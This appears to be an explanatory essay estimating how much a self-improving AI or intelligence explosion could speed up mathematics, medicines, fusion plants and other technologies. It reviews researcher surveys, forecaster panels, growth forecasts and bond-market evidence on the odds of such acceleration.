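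This is strong evidence that AI can advance very quickly where answers are easy to check, but much weaker evidence that other technologies will arrive sooner. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The famous proofs may contribute little, because scientists have long worked as if they knew the answers. OpenAI claimed in October to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, makes mathematical sense. Physicists already used the theory because its predictions match their experiments. Aircraft designers likewise simulate the air around a wing without a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. A fusion company would gain more from a faster way to simulate hot plasma, which AI's mathematical ability might help to find.

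### The evidence from biology

Biology offers fewer results, and they are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then asked whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery depended on years of human work, and it is hard to tell how much Claude added.

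Even an undisputed discovery of this kind would be a long way from a medicine. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct the bacterial enzyme Cas9, part of the CRISPR system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Regulators first approved a treatment based on this technique in late 2023.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), tested whether AI helps people with hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together resembled a virology workflow. 77 could use language models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet.

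Four people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The most notable difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a modest harm to a large benefit.

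The models are now more than a year old, and the participants were beginners, so the trial is a poor guide to what a skilled biologist could do with the best AI of late 2026. It does show that a model's good scores on biology questions need not carry over to the laboratory, since a beginner who knows the right procedure can still contaminate the cells.

### Twelve years of work

Suppose the gains do become broad, so that AI systems think about medicine and engineering as well as they prove theorems. A 12-year project might include 4 years of thinking and 8 years of experiments, trials and building. The table shows the effect of speeding up each part.

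| What speeds up | Thinking | Physical steps | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | – |
| Thinking, 100 times | 0.04 years | 8 years | 8.04 years | 1.5 times |
| Physical steps, 4 times | 4 years | 2 years | 6 years | 2 times |
| Both | 0.04 years | 2 years | 2.04 years | 5.9 times |

Making the physical steps four times faster saves more time than making the thinking a hundred times faster. Doing both speeds up the project by nearly twice the threefold gain expected from multiplying the separate speedups (1.5 × 2), because speeding up one part matters more when the other is no longer slowing the project. After both changes, even infinitely fast thinking would save only another two weeks.

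In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation used earlier, describes an economy as a chain of tasks with "weak links". If good work on one task cannot make up for poor work on another, total output depends mostly on the tasks that go worst, and improving the others soon stops helping. The 12-year project is a simple case. Adding up the times is equivalent to setting σ to 0.5 in the formula Whitfill and Wu used for researchers and chips, so physical work limits the gain however much thinking is available.

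Weak links can also make progress arrive late and suddenly. If AI improved drug design enormously while trials stayed slow, forecasters might see little change in the number of new medicines for years. A reform that shortened trials would then have a much larger effect than it would today. So slow results in the first few years would be poor evidence that AI would never speed up a technology.

The example is too pessimistic in treating the 8 years of physical work as fixed. A team with better judgement might reach the same result in three experiments instead of ten, or start two of them at the same time. The time saved depends on the technology.

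### A proof or an algorithm

Nearly all the work behind a proof is thinking or computing. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which had been open for almost 90 years, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof.

The slow steps that remain depend on people. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but only after publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. People can use the theorem before the prize is awarded, but they have to know it exists. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, reading a long OpenAI manuscript, noticed a possible solution to a problem open since the early 1970s. The model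 had used this solution as a step towards something else, and OpenAI had not announced it.

A new algorithm can be useful almost immediately if one company controls the computers it runs on. In 2025 Google said that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for finding algorithms, had discovered a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

Change takes much longer when many organisations have to act together. Aaronson expects some of the algorithms AI discovers to break encryption in use today. To prepare for a similar threat from quantum computers, the American standards agency NIST asked for new encryption methods in 2016, published the first standards in 2024 and plans to retire the older, vulnerable methods by 2035. AI could probably have proposed and attacked the candidate methods much faster. But companies would still have to replace old equipment, and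 governments would have to decide which new methods to trust.

### A new medicine

A drug company usually tests a new medicine in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and Phase 3 compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a large group. The table gives averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), a report by the trade group BIO and two research firms.

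| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 8% |

About one in thirteen drugs that enter trials wins approval, and OpenAI's success rate in mathematics may not have been much better. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, which led to the 372 groups of published results, or roughly one group for every eleven problems. The comparison is loose because a group can contain several results. But OpenAI could try thousands of problems because a failure used only computing time, whereas a drug that fails in Phase 2 may have taken six years.

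Better judgement would therefore help most obviously by reducing failures. If AI chose drugs so well that twice as many passed Phase 2, the overall success rate would rise from 8% to 16%. If a company tested ten drugs for the same disease at once, and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one approval would rise from about 56% to 82%. In practice, several may rely on the same theory of the disease and fail together, so AI would help most by suggesting a variety of theories.

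Fewer failures would make an early success more likely, but they would not shorten the trials of a drug that works. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, says it took 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease. It chose the candidate in early 2021 and published the results of a 71-patient Phase 2 trial in 2025, with larger trials still to come.

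The COVID vaccines show how much time a company can save in trials. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Companies saved time by overlapping the trial phases and starting manufacturing before they knew the results. Instant thinking would have cut two days from the design, although it might also have saved time in planning and analysis. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people in its final trial and then had to wait until enough of them caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked.

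Enrolling more people can shorten a trial that counts infections or heart attacks, because a group twice as large produces the same number in about half the time. But even a larger trial needs ten years to show what ten years of treatment does to the body. TAME, a proposed trial of whether the diabetes drug metformin delays age-related disease, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Even if AI cut discovery to one year and early trials and review to a combined two years, an ageing treatment that needed a trial as long as TAME would take nine years.

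Simulation might eventually replace some of this waiting. A good enough model of the body could predict that a drug would damage the liver, or show that an early change in the blood reliably signals slower ageing. But regulators would want to see such predictions come true in real patients before relying on them, so validating the first simulations would still take some slow trials. Until then, simulation would mostly help companies reject bad drugs earlier.

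Suppose a medicine works strongly and quickly, and that discovery and animal tests take five years before the average 10.5 years of trials and review. If AI cut discovery and animal tests to one year and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 15.5 years to 11.5. If the medicine's large effects and overlapping trial phases also cut trials and review to three years, the total would fall to four years.

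### A fusion plant

No company has yet built a commercial fusion plant, so the best evidence on timing comes from experimental machines and from ordinary nuclear plants, which split atoms instead of fusing them. ITER, the largest fusion experiment, shows how slow construction can be. Its member governments signed the agreement to build it in 2006 and hoped to switch it on in 2016. The project's 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and the use of full fusion fuel in 2039.

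Ordinary nuclear plants show how much construction times can vary. The company behind two new reactors at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. Main construction began in 2013, and the first reactor entered service in 2023. In the 1990s, Japanese companies built a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in about four years.

Physics doesn't explain a gap that large. At Vogtle, the builders started before the detailed design was complete and had to redo faulty work by suppliers with little recent reactor experience. AI systems could help with much of this by finishing the design before construction, finding clashes between parts, and planning the order of work. They could also prepare licence applications. Governments can simplify licensing too, as the American nuclear regulator did in 2023 when it decided to regulate fusion machines more like particle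 accelerators than nuclear reactors.

AI might save the most time by letting fusion researchers skip an experimental machine. They usually build one, learn from it for years, and then build a larger one. If AI could predict plasma behaviour well enough to go straight to a power plant, it might remove a decade or more. Wendelstein 7-X, a German experiment that started in 2015, gives some reason for hope. Physicists used computers to work out the complicated shape of its magnets, and its magnetic field closely matched the design. But assembling it still took more than a million hours of labour, and a company that skipped a machine would risk building a very expensive plant that didn't work.

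Some steps would be slow even with excellent planning. Fast neutrons will gradually damage the walls of a fusion plant, and engineers need to know how materials hold up after years of this. A more intense neutron source could do years of damage in months, but someone would have to build it first. Builders would also have to make and test enormous magnets.

In the earlier invented example, faster research alone cut the wait for a fusion plant from thirty years to about nineteen. If better planning and fewer test machines also halved the eighteen years of testing, licensing and building, the plant would arrive in about ten.

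### Robots in laboratories and factories

A laboratory running around the clock would operate 168 hours a week instead of the usual 40, or about four times as long. The fourfold speed-up of physical steps in the 12-year example therefore seems plausible for work that depends on people's hours. Longer operating hours would not speed up an experiment in which cells already grow overnight.

In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that none of the 41 was a new material. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly, but the software that interpreted the results was unreliable. Automated laboratories therefore depend on the same broad capabilities as the rest of science.

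The most ambitious reply to the weak-links argument is that robots could remove the physical limits. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such an industry could double about once a year with current physical technology. In the last stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

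If the number of capable robots doubled every year, a million would become only eight million after three years, but more than a billion after ten. Robots would be too scarce to matter much for a fusion plant that starts construction in the second year, while one that starts in the tenth might have all the labour it could use. More robots would also help more with building a hundred plants at once than with finishing the first one quickly, because some steps have to follow others.

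The estimate also assumes that mines, power stations and chip factories grow along with the robots, and that governments allow it. General-purpose robots have to learn in the physical world, where mistakes take time and money, so they are among the technologies that a narrow acceleration might not speed up. An industrial explosion could make many dates much earlier, but it would probably come several years after AI itself had accelerated.

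### How far the dates could move

The table compares the time from the start of serious work to first use, unless noted otherwise. The right-hand column assumes that AI is far better than human experts in the field and that nobody deliberately slows it down. Only the last row also assumes an industrial explosion. The figures for medicines and fusion come from the examples above, and the others are rough judgements.

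| Kind of technology | What sets the pace | Time with ordinary progress | Time with far better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, algorithms and ordinary software | Computing and checking | Months to many decades | Days to months |
| Software that many organisations must adopt together, such as new encryption | Trust and the replacement of old equipment | 10 to 20 years to wide use | 5 to 10 years to wide use |
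| Materials that a laboratory can test quickly | Making samples, then making the material in bulk | 10 to 20 years | 3 to 10 years |
| Medicines with large, quick effects | Clinical trials | About 15 years | About 4 years with shorter trials, or 11 to 12 without |
| Treatments whose benefits take years to appear, such as those for ageing | Following patients | About 18 years | About 9 years, or less if regulators accept an early sign of benefit |
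| Fusion plants and other large first-of-a-kind projects | Test machines, licensing and construction | About 30 years | 10 to 19 years |
| Technologies that need a vast new industry, such as large-scale manufacturing in space | Robots, energy and raw materials | Many decades, if ever | Little change at first, then possibly decades sooner if robots can build robots |

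## What surveys, panels and markets say about the odds

Most surveys cover only one step between automating AI research and technologies arriving sooner, such as when AI could do the research or whether progress would then speed up. Forecasts that seem to conflict may therefore be about different events. For example, a forecaster could, without contradiction, give a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by 2028 and only an 8% chance that AI will triple the pace of AI progress by 2029.

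### What AI researchers make of the argument

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, the group that studied jumps in past technologies. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it emailed 18,459 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Each person saw only some of the questions, so about 300 answered each of the three on an intelligence explosion.

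One question asked how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology, including AI itself. This loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
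| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Of the researchers surveyed, 53% gave the argument roughly even odds or better, including 29% who found it likely. A supporter could cite the first figure and a sceptic the second. Taking the middle of each range gives an average probability of about 44%.

That average is not the probability of an explosion. The argument's premise is that AI already does nearly all research in every field, and its conclusion is only that the loop "could" have this effect. A respondent might accept the reasoning and still expect slow experiments or regulators to prevent an explosion.

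In another question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then estimated the chance that global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. In the third question, about AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

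The typical respondent thus expected an enormous speed-up eventually but probably not at once, which is closer to the view that physical work sets the pace than to the view that a century of progress would fit into a few years. However, the question asks what happens after HLMI, and AI could automate AI research long before it could do every human task. People who expect an intelligence explosion think much of the acceleration would come between those two points, so they might not know how to answer.

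### The 2024 survey and the trouble with wording

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The equivalent date was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the first survey, in 2016.

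Other respondents were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2098, 56 years later than the forecast for every task. This gap makes no sense if both groups took the definitions literally, because an AI that could do every task could do every occupation. The gap was even wider in 2023, at 69 years. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large, although the definitions and the way the questions lead up to them probably contribute.

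The question format also affects the results. Some respondents give the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and others give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement calls. A date such as 2042 therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices.

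The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In a forum discussion titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano reasoned that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40% who gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad might represent only 20% of the field. If those who found the explosion argument likely were also three times as likely to respond, their share would fall from 29% to about 12%.

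A threefold difference is probably too pessimistic. AI Impacts paid each respondent in the 2023 survey $50, which should have attracted some people with no strong opinion, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. But similar response rates among, say, students and professors don't show whether believers and sceptics replied at similar rates. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* because she thinks people underrate the survey when they misunderstand its method.

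According to Portfolio, the authors also think the sample under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so respondents had seen none of the models that now write most of Anthropic's code.

### Tripling the pace by 2029

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about acceleration. They surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%.

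Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can estimate both and compare them with past trends, so forecasters who use effective compute to measure "acceleration" are less likely to mean different things by the word. If effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, tripling that pace would fit three years of growth into one, a thousandfold increase.

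The increase could come from any source, but chips alone could hardly produce it. If software and chips each account for half of the usual growth, and chips keep to their old pace, software would have to improve five times as fast to triple overall growth (0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3). AI could do most AI research and double the pace of software progress without coming near that threshold.

A forecaster would still need to know what followed the tripling, because one that faded after a year would count the same as one that led to a tenfold increase. The question also doesn't cover broad capabilities or finished technologies, and an explosion in 2031 would come after its deadline.

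The study was a pilot, so it is a weak basis for precise numbers, and it is now more than a year old. METR later found that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That finding uses a different measure and covers only one company, but it would probably have led some of these forecasters to raise their odds. The forecasters' 20% and 8% can't be compared directly with Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of three years' progress in one year, because the 60% assumes that full automation has already happened.

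### What people inside the companies expect

Surveys with fixed answers don't reveal much about why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked there before, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

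Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes on parts of research under human direction, and later runs whole research projects. After that their predictions diverged. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automated AI research, but they disagreed about its timing and speed. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

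Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This result can't be extended to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and looked for candidates by searching for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". They found another ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who think about the subject professionally are likely to consider it important, whichever side they take.

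The difference between academics and company researchers is more useful, because it bears on the larger surveys. If company staff are more likely to expect an explosion and less likely to be in AI Impacts' sample, the survey's average is lower than a census would give. Whether it is also further from the truth depends on why the two groups differ. Company staff see unreleased models and internal results. But they also often own shares that would rise in value if they were right, and people who doubted the project might never have joined.

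Company staff may soon have an even greater information advantage over outside forecasters. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI systems capable of doing AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the half who expected internal use are right, outside forecasters will have to judge the self-improvement loop without seeing those systems, which are its most important part.

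An online poll by the publication Cybernews is more recent but rougher. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 103 AI researchers answered between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 26% said that recursive self-improvement already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen.

The poll's definition only required AI to improve itself with reduced human involvement. Researchers looking at the same facts could disagree about whether that had happened, since Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research but people still direct it. The 26% may therefore reflect how respondents read the definition more than what they think AI can do. More than half of the same respondents said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

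### Forecasts by people who follow AI closely

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known personal forecast of 2026. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a blog post about his essay, quotes him as putting the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at "60%+". The Decoder reported that he put the chance by 2027 at about 30%.

Clark defines the event as an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". His 60% is therefore a forecast that AI research will be automated, or perhaps only that it could be, since people might still be running it. The chance of an explosion must be lower, because the successor might not arrive sooner or be much better than one built by people.

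*Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* also discusses a reply by Arun Rao, who objects that automating parts of AI research is different from running the whole process of building a leading model. Rao points to ProgramBench, a test in which AI systems try to rebuild large pieces of software. No model had completed any task, although according to the blog post the best one had done nearly all parts of most of them. The unfinished parts matter to Clark's forecast because people would still be needed to complete them.

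Others expect faster change. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published an update in November 2026. Its title, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Unlike Clark's forecast, this one is explicitly about the intelligence explosion. The group had previously pushed its expectations back, so the "After All" suggests how much such dates can move.

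The same month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), in Defense One, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. "Might" could mean a 5% or a 50% chance, so forecasters can't use the statement without a number.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expects much slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Combining the two expert medians implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

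The panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could take over AI research and still fail this test because it was a mediocre lawyer or therapist. So the panel's dates and Clark's view could both be right.

A critic found a different problem with an earlier panel question about whether AI in 2030 would look most like a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The Institute's report originally gave experts' answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a probability. The question had actually asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* explains. An expert who saw a 23% chance of everybody choosing it would therefore give the same answer as one who was certain that 23% of the panel would, and so that it wouldn't win a majority. The Institute corrected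 its report after the criticism.

| Event | Date | Probability or answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument for a tenfold technological speed-up is broadly correct | Within five years, if AI does nearly all research | 29% of respondents say likely, 24% about even, 47% unlikely | AI Impacts, 2023 survey |
| Technological progress dramatically faster, for example tenfold | Within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | AI Impacts, 2023 survey |
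| The same | Within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | AI Impacts, 2023 survey |
| AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | 50% | 2024 survey, reported by Portfolio |
| AI can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | 50% | 2024 survey, reported by Portfolio |
| Growth in effective compute three times as fast | By 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 |
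| AI able to build its successor without people | End of 2028 | More than 60% | Jack Clark, quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* |
| Intelligence explosion | 2027 | Named as the expected year | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
| Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Before 2100 | 80%, with a median of 2050 (experts) if it arrives | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
| Recursive self-improvement | Already exists in October 2026 | 26% of respondents say yes | Cybernews, reported by Playtech |

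The rows on faster progress and the AI Futures Project's forecast are about acceleration, and the rest are about what AI can do. The table leaves out Tadepalli's 49%, which is not a probability of an explosion.

### Economists' growth forecasts

Forecasts of economic growth are not very high, which suggests that not many people expect AI to compress decades of technological progress into a few years. Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030 and forecast growth under each. An investment newsletter, *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises the results.

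All the groups expected essentially no gain in annual growth in the slow scenario and a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points in the moderate one. Only the AI specialists expected growth of more than 4% a year in the rapid scenario, in which AI comes close to AGI. By comparison, Christiano's slow take-off begins with growth of about 19% a year.

The newsletter's author suspects the specialists of promoting their own industry, which may be part of the explanation. The specialists may also know more about what AI can do, while economists know more about how slowly past technologies affected output. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

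Low growth forecasts are strong evidence that most economists don't expect an explosion to transform the whole economy within a few years. They are much weaker evidence against an explosion that begins in software. For example, growth figures for the next five years would hardly change if AI designed excellent drugs in 2029 that were still in trials in 2031. A rapid scenario that stops near AGI also leaves out whatever a self-improving AI might do afterwards.

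### What bond prices imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be more careful than survey answers. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect available information.) Because rates were low at the time, they concluded that markets did not expect such AI within the next thirty years.

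The argument starts from how people divide their spending between now and later. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has little reason to save today, and may want to borrow. Lenders then have to offer savers more. Economists often summarise this as:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth rate of consumption

Here ρ (rho) is people's impatience, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 31%. AI that seemed likely to kill everyone would also raise rates, because people who expected to die would have less reason to save.

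Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later tested the first link with data from many countries and found that long-term real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. Halperin also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and others, so he is hard to dismiss as someone who rejects the idea of self-improving AI.

The argument works well against near-certainty but poorly against moderate odds. If a bond pays out once, after thirty years, and AI has made everyone extremely rich by then, the payment will be worth almost nothing to the bond's owner. A 20% chance of this would therefore cut the bond's price by at most 20%. That would raise its annual yield by at most −ln(0.8) ÷ 30, or about 0.7 percentage points, however fast the growth. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

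| Chance of explosive growth before the bond pays out | Largest rise in yield, 10-year bond | Largest rise in yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The yield on ten-year American inflation-linked bonds rose by more than three points between late 2021 and late 2023, as central banks fought inflation. An extra 0.7 points would be very hard to detect among movements of that size. Bond prices show that most investors aren't confident of explosive growth soon, but they don't show clearly whether investors put the chance at 20% or zero.

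People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, so that they own some shares or property when wages fall. This would push interest rates down even if total output were about to soar. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, ordinary savers' spending might not rise much, and forecasters could infer little about overall growth from the formula.

Markets could also be wrong. Investors who expect an explosion in 2035 could bet against long-term bonds, but they might lose money for years before anyone agreed with them. American share prices reached a record in February 2020, weeks after Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan. Prices fell quickly once investors took the pandemic seriously, so a low interest rate today would give little warning if investors changed their minds about AI just as quickly.

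*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if the new models had made investors expect explosive growth. In a standard economic model, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

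The result is some evidence against the view that investors were gradually coming to expect an explosion. But prices respond to surprises, so a very capable model could lower yields if investors had expected an even better one. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. The test ends before AI agents took over much of the coding at AI companies, so it can't show how investors have reacted since.

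All of these tests concern growth in what people can spend. If self-improving AI quickly produced superb mathematics and cheap software but factories and clinics changed slowly, the interest rates in the formula would barely move.

### How good these forecasters have been

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The forecasters also gave low odds to the scores AI later achieved on several other benchmarks.

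One miss on an event given a 2.3% chance could be bad luck, but several misses in the same direction suggest a shared error. Superforecasters have often done well by assuming that things will continue much as before. This assumption works for most political and economic questions, but it could fail badly for a technology that doubles every few months.

AI Impacts' respondents show a similar pattern. Their date for HLMI has moved earlier in each new edition of the survey, by 19 years in total between 2016 and 2024. If their forecasts had made full use of the evidence, new evidence should have moved the date later about as often as earlier. The 2023 respondents also gave AI about an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. By 2026, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a benchmark called PostTrainBench was comparing how well AI systems could do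 this in ten hours.

The Institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio notes that the panel is also far more cautious than the people who run AI companies. Those leaders may have been closer to the truth on benchmarks, but they need to attract investors, and short timelines help.

Experts have, however, overestimated AI's practical usefulness. Before METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, but AI slowed the developers down.

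The two errors suggest different corrections for different parts of the chain. Automating AI research largely means automating tasks that a computer can score, so forecasters have good reason to raise the panels' odds of it. The speed of clinical trials and power-plant construction is much less like a benchmark, so the past underestimates give little reason to expect technologies that depend on them sooner than the panels do.

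## How to include the scenario in a technology forecast

Forecasters who think self-improving AI might make a technology arrive sooner can ignore the possibility, state that their forecast assumes it won't happen, or estimate its probability and weight it accordingly in the forecast. The first two options can produce the same numbers, but readers will know the scenario is excluded only if the forecaster says so.

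A mixture forecast takes more work. The forecaster makes one forecast assuming an intelligence explosion and another assuming none, then averages their probabilities, weighted by how likely each scenario is.

### What some published forecasts leave out

Brain emulation, running a working model of a whole brain on a computer, is a useful example because forecasters have dated it under very different assumptions. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures. In the simulation, emulation arrives once computers are powerful enough, someone can scan a whole human brain, and neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model. Half of the successful futures had emulation before 2064, but only 2.4% had it before 2040. The simulation does not include the self-improving AI scenario, because nothing in it lets AI speed up the research.

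The 2.4% chance of emulation by 2040 covers only the simulated futures in which emulation eventually arrives. In a fifth of the simulations, computers never became good enough, so the chance of emulation by 2064, the median arrival date, is about 40% across all of them. That figure also assumes emulation is possible in principle. The early odds are also sensitive to the choice of data. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computing power, the median moved only five years, to 2059, but the chance before 2040 rose to 10%.

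In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that the first human brain emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls this optimistic and says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He is sceptical that AI could bring the date forward, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which can go only as fast as chemistry and physics allow. His scepticism is about how much AI would help, not how likely an intelligence explosion is, so his dates are not evidence against one.

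*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong post written with help from an AI model, broadly accepts Schons's estimate. It also estimates that emulation would take at least about a year if AGI arrived tomorrow. AI could analyse the images almost for free, but someone would still have to preserve, stain and photograph the tissue. Scanning one human brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes. Because scanning destroys the brain, the team would also want to test the whole process on mice first.

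That year is closer to a minimum than a forecast, since it assumes about $10 billion of equipment and few serious mistakes. Even so, the post and Schons differ by decades on AI's effect, although both stress the physical work. They also mean different things by emulation. Schons expects the first emulation to be of a generic human brain, while the post is about copying a particular person, which is harder.

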